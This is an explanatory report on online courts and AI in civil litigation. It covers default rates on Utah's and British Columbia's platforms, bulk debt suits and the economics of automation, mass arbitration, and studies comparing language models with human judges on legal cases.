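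Defaults rose in cases brought by businesses but not in those brought by individuals, such as a neighbour or a customer. This suggests that the confusing papers were not the whole problem, since they should have raised defaults in both groups. The estimate for individuals is rough, because the rates imply that they brought at most about one case in ten. One possible reason for the difference is that a plaintiff has to ask for a default judgment. The Markup reviewed dozens of cases in which payday lenders asked for one as soon as the 14 days were up. Someone suing for the first time might not know to do this, or might still be hoping for a reply.

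Misti Brunelle, who owns Action Rent to Own, believes the platform favours borrowers. She told The Markup that people very rarely came to the old hearings, and that she now agrees to payments as low as $10 a month with people who log in. Her company's default rate nevertheless rose from 49% to 65%. The platform may have given a better deal to borrowers who used it, while a larger share of borrowers lost without responding.

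The National Center for State Courts evaluated the pilot and reported mostly good results. Most cases ended five weeks sooner on average, fewer people had to attend hearings, and many logged in outside court hours. The evaluation's list of goals, republished by ADRIC, a Canadian association for mediators and arbitrators, began with lower default rates and included a more equal burden for first-time and repeat parties. The announcement includes no results for either goal. A faster case helps a borrower who wants to settle, but in a default it mostly lets the lender start collecting earlier.

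In June 2020, Constandinos Himonas, the Utah justice who led the project, wrote in a law review that the data showed no sign of an advantage for money lenders. By 2022, court officials told The Markup they knew about the rise in defaults and were concerned. The courts had taken about a year and a half to shorten the web address and add the QR code that the Arizona researchers had recommended. The new summons still did not mention the platform until its third page.

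### British Columbia's online tribunal

In British Columbia, Canada, people can also lose by default if they ignore an online claim, but the default rate there has fallen considerably. The province's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016, decides small claims of up to $5,000 (amounts for the tribunal are in Canadian dollars), condominium disputes of any size, some disputes about car accidents, and claims over intimate images shared without consent. It received 8,806 applications in the year to March 2025, of which 5,737 were small claims, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025).

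A case starts with the Solution Explorer, a free tool that asks simple questions and gives legal information based on the answers, along with letter templates and the right claim form. People used it 35,146 times that year, and about a quarter of these sessions led to a claim. The tribunal suggests that many of the other users solved their problem themselves. Some probably did, but others may have given up. The tool is anonymous, so its records don't show who did which.

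If the person goes ahead, the other side receives a notice and can respond online for free. The two sides can then negotiate on the platform. If they don't agree, a case manager tries to help them, and if that fails, a human tribunal member decides the case, usually from written evidence. Of the 4,715 small claims that closed in 2024/25, 47% ended in agreement or withdrawal, 23% ended in a final decision, and 22% ended in default or because a party broke the rules. The share ending in default or because of a rule violation was 39% in 2018/19.

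The tribunal decided about as many small claims on the evidence (1,081) as it closed because a party defaulted or broke the rules (1,044). In the county courts of England and Wales, by contrast, default judgments far outnumber trials. The comparison is loose, because deciding a case on paper costs much less than a trial and the tribunal may receive fewer bulk debt claims.

The tribunal says it has worked to get more people to respond, and several of its practices should help. People can use the phone, post or any of 65 government offices, though more than 99% choose online. Community legal advocates test new tools before release. The tribunal also generally cancels a default if the person never received the notice. In 2024/25 it approved 73 of 83 requests to cancel a default or similar decision, compared with 158 of 368 in the three years to March 2022. The annual report breaks down defaults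 by type of claim but not by type of applicant, so a change in who brings claims might explain some of the fall in defaults.

The average case took 277 days in 2024/25, up from 150 two years earlier, and 8,044 cases were open at the end of the year. Applications had grown by 66% in three years, partly because the tribunal had taken on new kinds of dispute, while its budget had not kept pace. Someone owed $2,000 may still find a cheap claim worth making, even if it takes nine months.

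In 2024/25, 80% of people who answered the tribunal's survey felt that it had treated them fairly, but only 51% thought it had handled their case in good time. Just 487 people replied to about 11,000 invitations. Of those who replied, 71% had brought the claim and only 20% were responding to one. About 71% had a college or university degree. The tribunal also invites people who lost by default, but someone who ignored a legal claim is unlikely to fill in a survey about it. The results therefore mostly reflect the experience of claimants and people with degrees.

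Most people appear before the tribunal without a lawyer, so the outcome can depend heavily on how actively its members look for the facts. British Columbia's Supreme Court reached different conclusions about how active they must be in two 2024 cases. In one, it set aside a tribunal order requiring a condominium owner to undo alterations that the owner said the building's council president had approved. The court held that when parties have no lawyers, a tribunal member must consider whether a fair result needs an oral hearing, even if nobody asks for one. It also found that the member should have asked about conflicting evidence on who had made some of the alterations.

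In the other case, about a repaired ceiling, a homeowner refused to let the contractor's expert into the house, and the tribunal relied on the homeowner's expert. The court upheld the decision, partly because the contractor had never asked the tribunal to order an inspection. A lawyer would probably have known to ask. An online tribunal can therefore simplify the forms and still leave an inexperienced party at a disadvantage in obtaining evidence.

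In England and Wales, people can bring and answer money claims online. Sargeant reports that uptake of court digitisation projects in the UK has varied between groups of users, and recommends testing whether AI tools repeat this pattern.

### Race, age and what the judge can see

An online procedure can also hide a person's appearance from the judge. In *Are Litigation Outcome Disparities Inevitable?*, Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy (2020) used state court data to compare online and face-to-face cases about civil infractions, which are minor violations such as traffic offences. After they controlled for other differences between the cases, results in face-to-face cases differed by race and age but not by gender. The race and age gaps faded in online cases.

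Rabinovich-Einy described what appears to be the same research in an interview for The Algemeiner's *75% of Lawsuits Will be Handled Online Within a Decade*. It covered several thousand cases and used data from Matterhorn, a platform in more than 50 American courts. Human judges decided the cases on Matterhorn, so the study is evidence about hiding a person's appearance rather than replacing the judge with AI.

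Mentovich and colleagues describe the gaps in face-to-face cases as consistent with implicit bias. This caution is appropriate because the researchers did not randomly assign people to online or in-person hearings. Drivers who contest a ticket online may differ from those who go to court, and records of the charge and result don't include everything a judge hears in the room.

We can also learn little from the findings about the inequality between a borrower and a payday lender. The study compared groups of drivers who all faced the same opponent, the state. A payday lender's main advantages are its records and its experience with hundreds of similar cases, and it keeps both when the judge cannot see the borrower. A fairer judge also cannot help a borrower who never logs in. A platform could reduce racial bias against the people who take part while increasing the number who lose by default.

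Some of the same researchers see more danger in moving criminal cases online. In *Online courts*, Mentovich and Rabinovich Einy warn that it can undermine a defendant's right to be present and to confront witnesses.

### Design choices that decide who benefits

The most important choice is how to treat a defendant who does nothing. In Utah, if the lender fails to register, the court dismisses the case, but the lender can file it again. If the borrower fails to register, the court can enter a judgment against them for the whole debt. Among the American systems that The Markup examined, only Utah's allowed an automatic default for not registering. In the others, using the platform was optional or the case went to a regular hearing.

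Utah excuses people from using the platform if they have a disability, no internet access or difficulty with English, but they have to file a form to ask. Someone who cannot understand the papers may well not know about the form. It would be safer to send every case in which the defendant has not registered to a hearing, though some defendants would still not take part. Even before the platform started, more than two-fifths of cases in West Valley City ended in default.

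Platforms also differ in what they tell people about their rights. In many places, a borrower sued over a debt that is past the legal time limit has to raise this as a defence, and one who has never heard of the rule will probably just offer to pay in instalments. Utah's facilitators can ask questions about the evidence, but they cannot decide legal issues or predict who would win. A platform could add one question to its form, asking every defendant for the date of the last payment, and explain the time limit if the debt looks too old. Butler and colleagues suggested a similarly simple tool, a calculator for checking the interest.

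The timing of settlement matters for the same reason. On Utah's platform, the two sides normally have 14 days to negotiate before the facilitator sends the case to trial. This helps borrowers who owe the money, because a judge at trial can only decide whether the debt is due and cannot order a payment plan. But it is risky for borrowers with a good defence, who could sign it away on a phone without having spoken to anyone on their side. According to Utah Courts' *Online Dispute Resolution* (2019), a settlement can include a term that turns it into a court judgment as soon as the facilitator files it.

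British Columbia's tribunal also encourages settlement: it usually refunds both sides' fees if they agree before a decision. But it offers legal information at the start, through the Solution Explorer. Some users still complained in its survey that staff could not give them legal advice. A neutral tribunal would find it hard to give such advice, since advice that helps one party usually hurts the other. The platform could avoid this problem by linking users to an independent adviser, as long as the adviser had time to reply.

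Courts can reduce these problems by designing platforms with the people most likely to be sued. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2019) warned that developers sometimes design platforms with little feedback from users, and advised courts to work with advocates for vulnerable groups. Utah asked for its usability study after the platform had run for more than a year, when lenders were already filing many cases.

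Whoever pays for the software can influence these choices. Taxpayers fund nearly all of British Columbia's tribunal, whose fees brought in about $635,000 in 2024/25, or 4% of its costs. The average dispute cost $2,109 to resolve. Utah's courts built their own platform and have offered the code to other courts, but without technical support, according to the National Center for State Courts.

Private platforms often sell to companies. Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed, three lawyers at a South African firm, recommend AI-supported dispute resolution to companies with many small disputes, because savings on each case add up quickly (*(A)I rest my case*, 2026). They describe platforms where each side enters an amount it would accept, and an algorithm looks for an overlap without showing either figure to the other side. This could protect a customer from revealing how little they would take, but a company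 that uses the system every day can learn which offers people accept.

### How much of this is AI

The platforms in Utah and British Columbia mostly consist of forms, messages and deadlines. British Columbia's Solution Explorer gives people information that the tribunal's vice chairs have reviewed and approved. Utah's facilitators are people, and Utah Courts' *Rules of Court-Annexed Alternative Dispute Resolution Comment Period Closes July 13, 2026* (2026) proposed putting them under the same code of ethics as the courts' other providers of dispute resolution. The evidence on defaults is therefore about moving a court procedure online, and little of it bears directly on AI.

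Courts have begun to use AI, mainly for their own work. Judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot since April 2025. Sargeant reports that Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, has described judges using AI to transcribe speech, find inconsistencies in draft judgments and check whether details in an anonymised judgment could reveal someone's identity. In February 2026 the government announced that it would expand the use of AI in courts, including to schedule cases and summarise judgments. These tools might shorten queues, which would help anyone waiting for money, but they don't help defendants who cannot register.

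AI could also take over some of the facilitator's work. The Arizona researchers suggested in 2020 that a chatbot could answer routine questions on Utah's platform and call a human when necessary. Mediating is harder. *ProMediConv* (2026) tested language models as mediators using 972 Chinese cases and found persistent limitations. It measured how the parties' states changed during the conversation, which does not show whether the agreement was fair. An AI mediator might become very good at persuading a tenant or borrower to accept a poor offer.

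AI may be most useful to a person being sued before they use the platform. Someone in Thompson's position today could photograph the summons and ask a general chatbot what to do. A good chatbot should find the 14-day deadline on page three and explain how to register. Courts could make this easier by putting the deadline and a phone number on the first page, which would also help people who do not use AI.

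## Lawsuits filed in bulk: what automation does for creditors and landlords

The payday lenders on Utah's platform are small next to the national debt buyers, which buy unpaid accounts from banks and sue the people who owe the money. A debt buyer starts with a data file of thousands of names and amounts and puts each account through the same steps. Large landlords do something similar with unpaid rent. Both were filing in bulk long before generative AI. AI can lower their costs further, but it can also help defendants answer the lawsuits, and who gains depends mostly on how many defendants answer.

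### From a data file to a wage deduction

A creditor sued Cohlette Carlino, who was raising three children alone, for $1,063 on an old credit card debt. Her case was one of about 24 listed that day in the small claims court in Lynn, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2024. One lawyer represented all the plaintiffs, and only a few defendants had come. The lawyer approached Carlino, and she signed an agreement that she owed the full amount, although she did not know how the debt had arisen. She later told a reporter that she had not realised she could refuse.

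Rosenbloom (2026) retells this story in *The Pervasive and Troubling Use of Coverage Attorneys in Assembly-Line Litigation* to show how the business works. A case like Carlino's often begins when a bank gives up on an account and sells it. According to a 2013 federal report that Rosenbloom cites, debt buyers paid an average of four cents per dollar of debt, so a $1,000 account cost about $40. The seller usually hands over few documents and does not guarantee that the figures are right.

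The buyer then chooses whom to sue. In the New York Times article *It’s Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026), David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who studies these cases, says the cost of each extra suit has fallen. Technology makes it easier to analyse large batches of accounts, so buyers can now profit from smaller balances.

At a collection law firm, non-lawyer staff do much of the work of putting the chosen names and balances into a standard complaint. The firm then arranges delivery. In Massachusetts small claims cases, an ordinary letter is enough, even though the address may be years old. One study of state courts found signs of delivery problems in about a third of its main sample. But better delivery would not bring everyone to court. In Maryland, 85% of people who had properly received a debt buyer's papers still filed no written defence.

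If the debtor doesn't answer the lawsuit, the firm asks for a default judgment. If the debtor turns up, the firm usually sends a "coverage attorney", a substitute lawyer who handles its hearings for the day and may know only the debtor's name and the sum claimed. Firms use these substitutes because four lawyers can file hundreds of cases across a state but can't attend all the hearings. Rosenbloom interviewed a former collection lawyer whose three firms had all relied on them. Coverage attorneys often lack the authority to negotiate, so a debtor who disputes the claim may have to come back another day or give in.

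The last step is to collect the money. In 2019, creditors were taking part of the wages of about 1% of American workers, according to research summarised by The Journalist's Resource. The deductions lasted about five months and took about 11% of gross earnings. Massachusetts allows 12% annual interest on judgments, which would add about $128 a year to a debt like Carlino's.

A landlord has less to do because it already has the lease, the tenant's address and a record of the rent. Nori's *The AI Arms Race Is Coming for Tenants* names several companies, including EasyEviction and SueYa, that offer landlords faster filing with less human involvement.

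### Who files and who answers

Creditors filed up to 4.7 million debt suits in the United States in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025). There is no newer national count, but filings have since risen sharply in many places. In Massachusetts they reached 146,000 in 2025, up more than 60% from two years earlier, GBH News (2026) reported from new court data. Nine companies filed more than three-quarters of the state's suits.

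The ten largest filers have also taken a bigger share of debt suits in every state for which Pew Charitable Trusts gives figures.

| State | Top ten filers' share, 2019 | Top ten filers' share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 63.9% | 80.2% |
| North Dakota | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Minnesota | 53.2% | 66.4% |
| Wisconsin | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| Indiana | 27.7% | 47.4% |
| Virginia | 31.4% | 47.4% |

One debt buyer, LVNV Funding, accounts for much of the growth. In the four states with data, it filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019, and it filed 23% of all debt suits, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). Fewer than 4% of people facing debt suits have a lawyer.

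Default rates vary with the court and with what researchers count. In Massachusetts, 56% of debt cases ended in default in 2025. In Minnesota, a 2023 report found a default rate of 82% in the main trial courts and 54% in the small claims courts. Studies that counted answers found that fewer than 9% of defendants in California and 4% in Oregon had filed one.

Eviction filings are also concentrated, but in particular buildings. *Preliminary Analysis* (Hartley, 2026) covers the places tracked by the Eviction Lab, a research group, where about a third of American renters live. Landlords there filed 1.23 million cases in 2025, about one for every 13 renting households. In Albuquerque and South Bend, 100 buildings produced more than half of the local cases.

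Cheap filing matters less if the claims are right. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) checked 100 default judgments that a California court had given to debt buyers. In 37 cases the papers contained errors that the buyer should have corrected before judgment. In four the court should have awarded less, and in another four it should have refused judgment, for example because the debt was too old. Most of the judgments seem to have been for the right amount on the papers, but at this rate a court that grants thousands a year would get hundreds wrong. The audit could not show whether defendants had received the papers or had a defence that was not in the file.

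A rule requiring better evidence does not help if nobody enforces it. Connecticut has required fuller documents from debt buyers since 2011. Researchers randomly selected 88 debt buyer suits from 2021 and 2022 and found that none included all the required documents, yet most still ended in a default judgment.

### Whether AI is behind the rise

Nobody knows how many debt suits AI helped to write, because courts cannot track this. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, told The Journalist's Resource that she would be surprised if law firms were not using AI for first drafts in debt cases. Companies sell it for this purpose. Litmas AI, for instance, offers collection lawyers a tool that prepares default judgment motions and enforcement papers, though its advertising does not show how many firms use it.

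The Center suggested in June 2025 that AI might explain part of the rise in filings. Contract cases, which include debt suits and evictions, grew by 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, while other civil cases did not grow. Robinson argued in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* that nothing in the economy explained the difference.

This is doubtful for the earlier years because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, too late to explain the larger of the two increases. Pandemic relief for borrowers and tenants was also ending, and household debt was rising. Experts who spoke to GBH News blamed the end of that relief, the lending practices of the largest creditors and an aggressive push by debt buyers and banks to file more cases.

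AI is a more plausible cause of the later growth. In 12 states and territories, cases brought by sellers and creditors rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 in 2025, according to preliminary figures in the National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*. Injury cases grew only modestly, although lawyers can use AI for those too. AI may save more work on each debt suit because these suits are more repetitive, but a rise in missed debt payments would produce the same pattern.

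Landlords have had similar software to creditors, yet eviction filings fell slightly in 2025, from 1.25 million to 1.23 million in the places the Eviction Lab tracks. A landlord can evict only its own tenants and loses rent while a flat is empty, whereas a debt buyer can always buy more debts to sue over. Cheaper filing should therefore increase debt suits more than evictions.

Small landlords may gain little from general chatbots. Rau's *Using AI Rental Forms Can Lead To Longer Evictions* reports that a mediator in Boston has seen more small landlords use AI to write and file notices, and warns that these forms can lead to extra time in court. A landlord with one flat has much the same trouble checking a chatbot's work as a tenant does.

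AI has probably added to the growth in debt suits since 2023, but the evidence does not show how much. Debt buyers have been automating for decades, and debt suits more than doubled between 1993 and 2013 without the use of language models.

### An illustration: the return on one suit

A simple formula helps to show how automation on each side changes the result. The numbers below are invented. Suppose a filer sues over a debt from which it would collect V dollars if it won. A share a of defendants answer, and the filer wins a share q of those contested cases. Each suit costs c to file, and each contest costs a further k. On average, the filer earns

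return per suit = (1 − a)V + aqV − c − ak.

The first term is the money from defaults, and the second is the money from contested cases that the filer wins. If V is $1,000, a is 30%, q is 60%, c is $100 and k is $400, the filer collects an average of $700 per filed case from defaults and $180 from contested cases, spends $100 on filing and $120 on contests, and keeps $660.

Suppose AI cuts the filer's costs to $20 for filing and $100 for a contest, and defendants' use of AI doubles the share who answer, from 30% to 60%. The last column shows the smallest V at which the filer breaks even.

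| Who uses AI | Share who answer | Filing cost | Contest cost | Return per suit | Break-even V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | $100 | $400 | $660 | $250 |
| Only the filer | 30% | $20 | $100 | $830 | $57 |
| Only defendants | 60% | $100 | $400 | $420 | $447 |
| Both | 60% | $20 | $100 | $680 | $105 |

When both sides use AI, the filer is only $20 better off per suit than when neither does. The average defendant pays $760 instead of $880, not counting their own time. So $120 of the $140 that automation saves the filer on each suit goes to defendants. For people who would have been sued anyway, AI on both sides narrows the gap with filers.

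But the break-even amount has fallen from $250 to $105, so a creditor can now profit from a suit over $150 that would once have lost money. If AI makes many small debts worth pursuing, defendants as a group could pay more even though each suit costs them less. Some will owe the money, which the creditor is entitled to collect, but others will pay money they don't owe because answering the suit is more trouble than $150 is worth.

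The result depends most on a, the share of defendants who answer. The illustration starts from 30%, far above the rates in California and Oregon. If the share is 4% and AI on both sides doubles it to 8%, the filer's return rises from $868 to $940, because the filer saves on every case and very few defendants use the new help. With the illustration's other numbers, the share would have to rise from 30% to 64% to cancel the filer's gain.

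The filer's win rate matters too. If AI helps defendants write better answers and q falls from 60% to 50%, the filer's return with AI on both sides drops from $680 to $620, less than it earned before anyone had AI. Debt buyers' files often lack documents, so an answer that demands proof could well lower q. But many of the new answers might be weak, and the Arizona eviction trial suggests that some people can do worse by contesting a case than by settling it.

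Filing costs may not fall to $20, since software does not reduce court fees. V is the money the filer collects, which may be much less than the judgment if the debtor has no job or savings.

The formula also leaves out the filer's option to drop a case once the defendant answers. If contesting a case costs the filer $400 and the filer wins 60% of the time, continuing is worthwhile only when V is more than about $667. If automation cuts that cost to $100, the threshold falls to about $167. A defendant who owes $500 could once have ended the case just by answering, because the filer would have lost money by continuing. Automation removes that protection, even if the defendant's chances at a hearing stay the same.

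### Who gets the better technology

In the illustration, both sides get equally useful tools. In *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, David and Nora Freeman Engstrom (2023) argue that this is unlikely because the most powerful tools need data that only repeat players have. Most disputes end in confidential settlements, so an injured driver knows only the offer they have received, while the insurer knows what it paid in thousands of other cases.

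Their main example is Colossus, a program that most large American car insurers have used. Before Colossus, an experienced adjuster valued an injury by adding up the medical bills, multiplying by two or three and adjusting for the circumstances. With Colossus, the adjuster answers a series of questions about the injury, the treatment and even the claimant's lawyer. The program turns the answers into a severity score and then, using the insurer's own data, into a recommended range. Some insurers require a supervisor's approval before an adjuster can go outside that range.

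A review by the consulting firm McKinsey found that the insurer Allstate paid about 20% less on claims valued this way. Some insurers reportedly left large awards out of the data or lowered the resulting valuations. Claimants' lawyers could have refused the low offers and gone to trial, but the median jury award in a car case in 2005 was $17,000, from which a lawyer would earn about $5,500, and few lawyers could afford to try many cases for that fee.

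Some of that 20% may have been fair. The Engstroms accept that Colossus made payments more consistent and probably reduced both payments on fraudulent claims and the influence of racial bias. But claimants could not see the data, so they could not tell a fairer valuation from one that was merely lower.

The second example is the tools that Walmart developed with a law firm and a technology company. These tools draft routine court papers and reportedly predict how a case will end and what it will cost. Walmart can then settle with people who have strong claims and good lawyers, and fight the rest. The Engstroms call this the "litigation of losers". Galanter predicted such selection in 1974, and better prediction makes it more precise. In states where judges compare an award with past ones, this selection could also lower damages for people who never dealt with Walmart.

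This argument works better for injury claims than for debts. The value of a broken leg is uncertain, so private data about past settlements are very useful. A debt claim states an amount, and many of the possible defences are public: the debt is too old, the amount is wrong, or the buyer cannot prove that it owns the account. A chatbot can explain these without confidential data. A debt buyer's private knowledge is mostly about debtors, such as who tends to ignore court papers and who has wages that can be garnished.

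The Engstroms describe and reject the opposing view that technology narrows the gap between litigants by cutting the cost of legal help and letting small firms take on large ones. On this view, people who start with nothing should gain the most. A debt buyer already has templates, staff and lawyers, and AI makes these somewhat cheaper. A debtor with no lawyer can go from ignoring a claim to answering it. In the illustration, each defendant who makes this change saves an average of $400, while the filer saves $80 per suit.

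SoloSuit, which sells help with answering debt claims, says AI can do about the first 80% of the work on an answer, including the usual defences. Filing an answer does seem to help debtors. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) cites studies from several places that found debtors with lawyers were more likely to win or settle, though lawyers may have chosen the better cases. *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* (2023), another chapter in the same book, suggests that even the prediction tools that worry the Engstroms could lower the price of legal services by reducing uncertainty, if developers can overcome the limits of data and money.

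Court figures do not yet show debtors catching up with creditors. In Massachusetts the default rate rose in 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared. The rise does not prove that chatbots fail to help, because debt buyers have been filing more of the cases and people are less likely to answer a company they have never heard of. But it suggests that most debtors have not used AI to respond, and that the leveller view describes what AI could do for a debtor who uses it.

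### A tool for people who never answer

The Engstroms thought it mostly infeasible for governments to provide legal technology to everyone, but by 2025 David Engstrom was helping to build some of this technology. According to Stanford HAI, he told a seminar that AI had "massive access-widening potential", but he wanted courts to provide the tools rather than a private market.

Worledge and colleagues, a team that includes him, have now tested the program for checking default judgments. Los Angeles court staff do this check on up to 30,000 debt cases a year, with a few minutes for each. The program searches the case file, which averages 55 pages, for the evidence California law requires. It then marks each requirement as met or not and quotes the passages it relied on so a person can check them.

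In a trial, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each. Those with the program were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster. On requirements that took a lot of searching, they made up to 53% fewer errors. Pew Charitable Trusts reports the 53% reduction without saying that it was the largest for any requirement. The students had more time per case than court staff do, so the program might help staff more, although staff have far more practice. The program ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have long surpassed.

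This kind of automation protects people who do nothing, which no chatbot can. It would hardly deter a debt buyer. If a court used it to refuse 4% of default judgments, the filer in the first row of the illustration would lose only $28 per suit. But a person whose debt was too old to sue over would keep $1,000. Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 that require debt buyers to file better evidence and courts to check it. Courts would be more likely to carry out those checks with such a program.

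### Mass arbitration

Automation has also let people with small individual claims act together. Many American companies' contracts require disputes to go to arbitration, where a private, paid arbitrator decides instead of a judge. The contracts usually also forbid class actions, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint. The Supreme Court upheld such a ban in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). After that, a customer overcharged by $30 had little practical remedy, because almost nobody arbitrates alone over $30. But companies had often promised to pay most of the arbitration fees to make the process look fair.

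From about 2018, some law firms made that promise very expensive. They found claimants through online advertising, signed them up on web forms and put each person's details into a standard demand, much as a debt buyer prepares complaints. Each demand triggered a separate fee. In *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020), a federal judge in California ordered the company to arbitrate individually with 5,010 of its couriers. DoorDash owed $1,900 for each courier, or about $9.5 million in total, before anyone had heard a case. Consumers used the same method against Amazon, filing about 75,000 demands over its Echo speakers.

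These campaigns relied more on web forms and templates than on AI, but they show how automation can help one-shotters. A debt buyer profits when the people it sues don't respond, but a company in mass arbitration could not ignore the claims, because it owed a fee for each one whether or not the claim had merit. The claimants also had a repeat player representing them, a law firm that expected a share of thousands of settlements.

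The fees put pressure on a company even when the claims are weak, and companies accused the law firms of filing claims without checking them. In *Wallrich v. Samsung* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to make Samsung arbitrate with about 35,000 people because their lawyers had not proved that these people had arbitration agreements with it.

Companies also rewrote their contracts. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 and let customers sue in court, and the games company Valve did the same in 2024. Other companies kept arbitration but made it harder to use in bulk. Some now require each customer to send a personal notice and attend an informal meeting before filing. Some group similar claims and have arbitrators decide a few test cases first, while the remaining customers wait.

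Judges have rejected some of these terms. Verizon's contract let only ten of a law firm's similar cases go ahead at a time. A federal judge in California refused to enforce it in 2022, partly because some customers could have waited more than a century. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), an appeals court rejected the mass-claim rules that Ticketmaster's owner had adopted by switching to a new arbitration provider. But a company can rewrite its terms for millions of customers at once, and claimants' lawyers may then need years of litigation to defeat each new version.

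## How AI judges respond to law, sympathy and better advocacy

Bulk filers win most of their cases because the defendant doesn't respond. When both sides take part, the quality of the argument matters, and a party who can pay for a better lawyer may win a case that a poorer one would lose. An AI judge might reduce this advantage by applying the law the same way whoever is arguing, or increase it if skilful writing affects a language model's decisions more than a person's.

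Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Judge AI* that some judges and private arbitrators have begun to use language models for legal analysis. To see how such models decide cases, they have twice given AI a case that other researchers had prepared for experiments on US federal judges. The first was a war crimes appeal and the second was a road accident case, which is much closer to a court's ordinary work.

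### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The legal scholars Klerman and Spamann wrote the accident case and had 61 federal judges decide it. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave the same case papers to GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

In the case, a woman was severely injured while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judge had to decide only which state's law applied.

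Which state's law applied depended on where the court sat. Under Wyoming's rule, courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, a looser test that calls for judgment. Its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both parties lived. They created eight versions of the case by varying the court, the place of the accident and which party deserved more sympathy (a paramedic, for example, rather than a drug dealer).

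Each judge had 50 minutes with the facts, a brief from each side and the full text of the legal sources. GPT-5 received the same material, decided each version 25 times and chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52% of the time, close to chance. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party to a statistically significant degree.

The judges did, however, tend to avoid the cap. Nebraska law was correct for only 54% of them, but 69% chose it. In one South Dakota version, the law pointed to the cap but the injured woman was the more sympathetic party, and only about 18% of the judges who received it applied the cap.

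Other models varied. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs, and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. Two older models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, did so in only 50%. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people lived, which was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. A court using GPT-4.1 to save money would have repeated that error in every such Wyoming case.

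Posner and Saran acknowledge that running GPT-5 200 times is like asking one judge the same questions repeatedly. The perfect score shows that the model was consistently accurate on one legal problem, but it gives little indication of how often GPT-5 would be right across the variety of cases a county court hears in a week.

### A war crimes appeal

The earlier experiment used a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in the case of a general convicted of helping others to commit war crimes. Spamann and Klöhn had adapted it for 31 federal judges and later for 91 law students. They varied whether an earlier decision supported upholding the conviction or overturning it. They also varied the defendant, who was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. They considered his character legally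 irrelevant to the appeal.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, decided the appeal 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. The results differed most when the earlier decision supported the conviction but the defendant was remorseful. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with about 91% of the students and about 40% of the judges. Across all the versions, GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of the defendant's character, while the judges were significantly harsher on the unrepentant defendant and did not significantly follow precedent.

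None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so an appeal court or losing party would have found no sign of it there. Three judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they had chosen, perhaps because they had less than an hour, whereas GPT-4o never did so.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges take sympathy into account and that it should too, it mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should consider the consequences of a ruling, it gave practical reasons for the result it had already reached.

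Some newer models reacted to the defendant's character. Posner and Saran tested four models that could read the whole case file, each at two randomness settings. The defendant's character affected the result in four of the eight tests, and in one of those tests the model was harsher on the remorseful man. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either setting.

Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed subtle cues because it had to work from summaries of the longest documents. This is doubtful because, by their own account, the details about the defendant were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. It seems more likely that models differ, so a court would have to test the particular model it planned to use.

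Appeals to emotion can also harm the person who makes them. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in controversial American criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. Emotional statements by defendants sometimes led to harsher verdicts, possibly because the models treated them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. A lawyer might warn a client about this risk, but a defendant without a lawyer might not know about it.

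### Whether the judges were wrong

Posner and Saran hesitate to say that the judges erred when they departed from the law. Under South Dakota's test, a court should weigh several connections, including the place of the injury, and the state where both people live is only "likely" to matter most. One judge who chose Kansas pointed out that the car had been rented and the woman treated there. Posner and Saran think a South Dakota court could reasonably decide that way, and if so, the real gap between GPT-5 and the judges is smaller than the difference between 100% and 52%.

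This objection is much weaker for Wyoming, where the rule leaves little to weigh. On average, about 77% of judges followed the law in the four versions set in Wyoming, compared with 45% in the four set in South Dakota. GPT-5 therefore still did better than the judges under Wyoming's clear rule, but by a much smaller margin than in South Dakota.

Their second doubt applies to both states. Judges may bend a rule because following it would be unjust, and the public may accept courts partly because judges do this. A cap that leaves a badly injured person with a third of her damages is an obvious example of a rule judges might bend. In 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap because it violated the right to a jury trial.

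In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the human judges, because it decided much as the law students did and few people would want students to replace judges. But students might be worse judges overall and still follow precedent better, which is most of what a judge does in a routine debt case. Posner and Saran also suggest that AI could resolve some low-stakes disputes under clear rules, as long as human judges could review its decisions.

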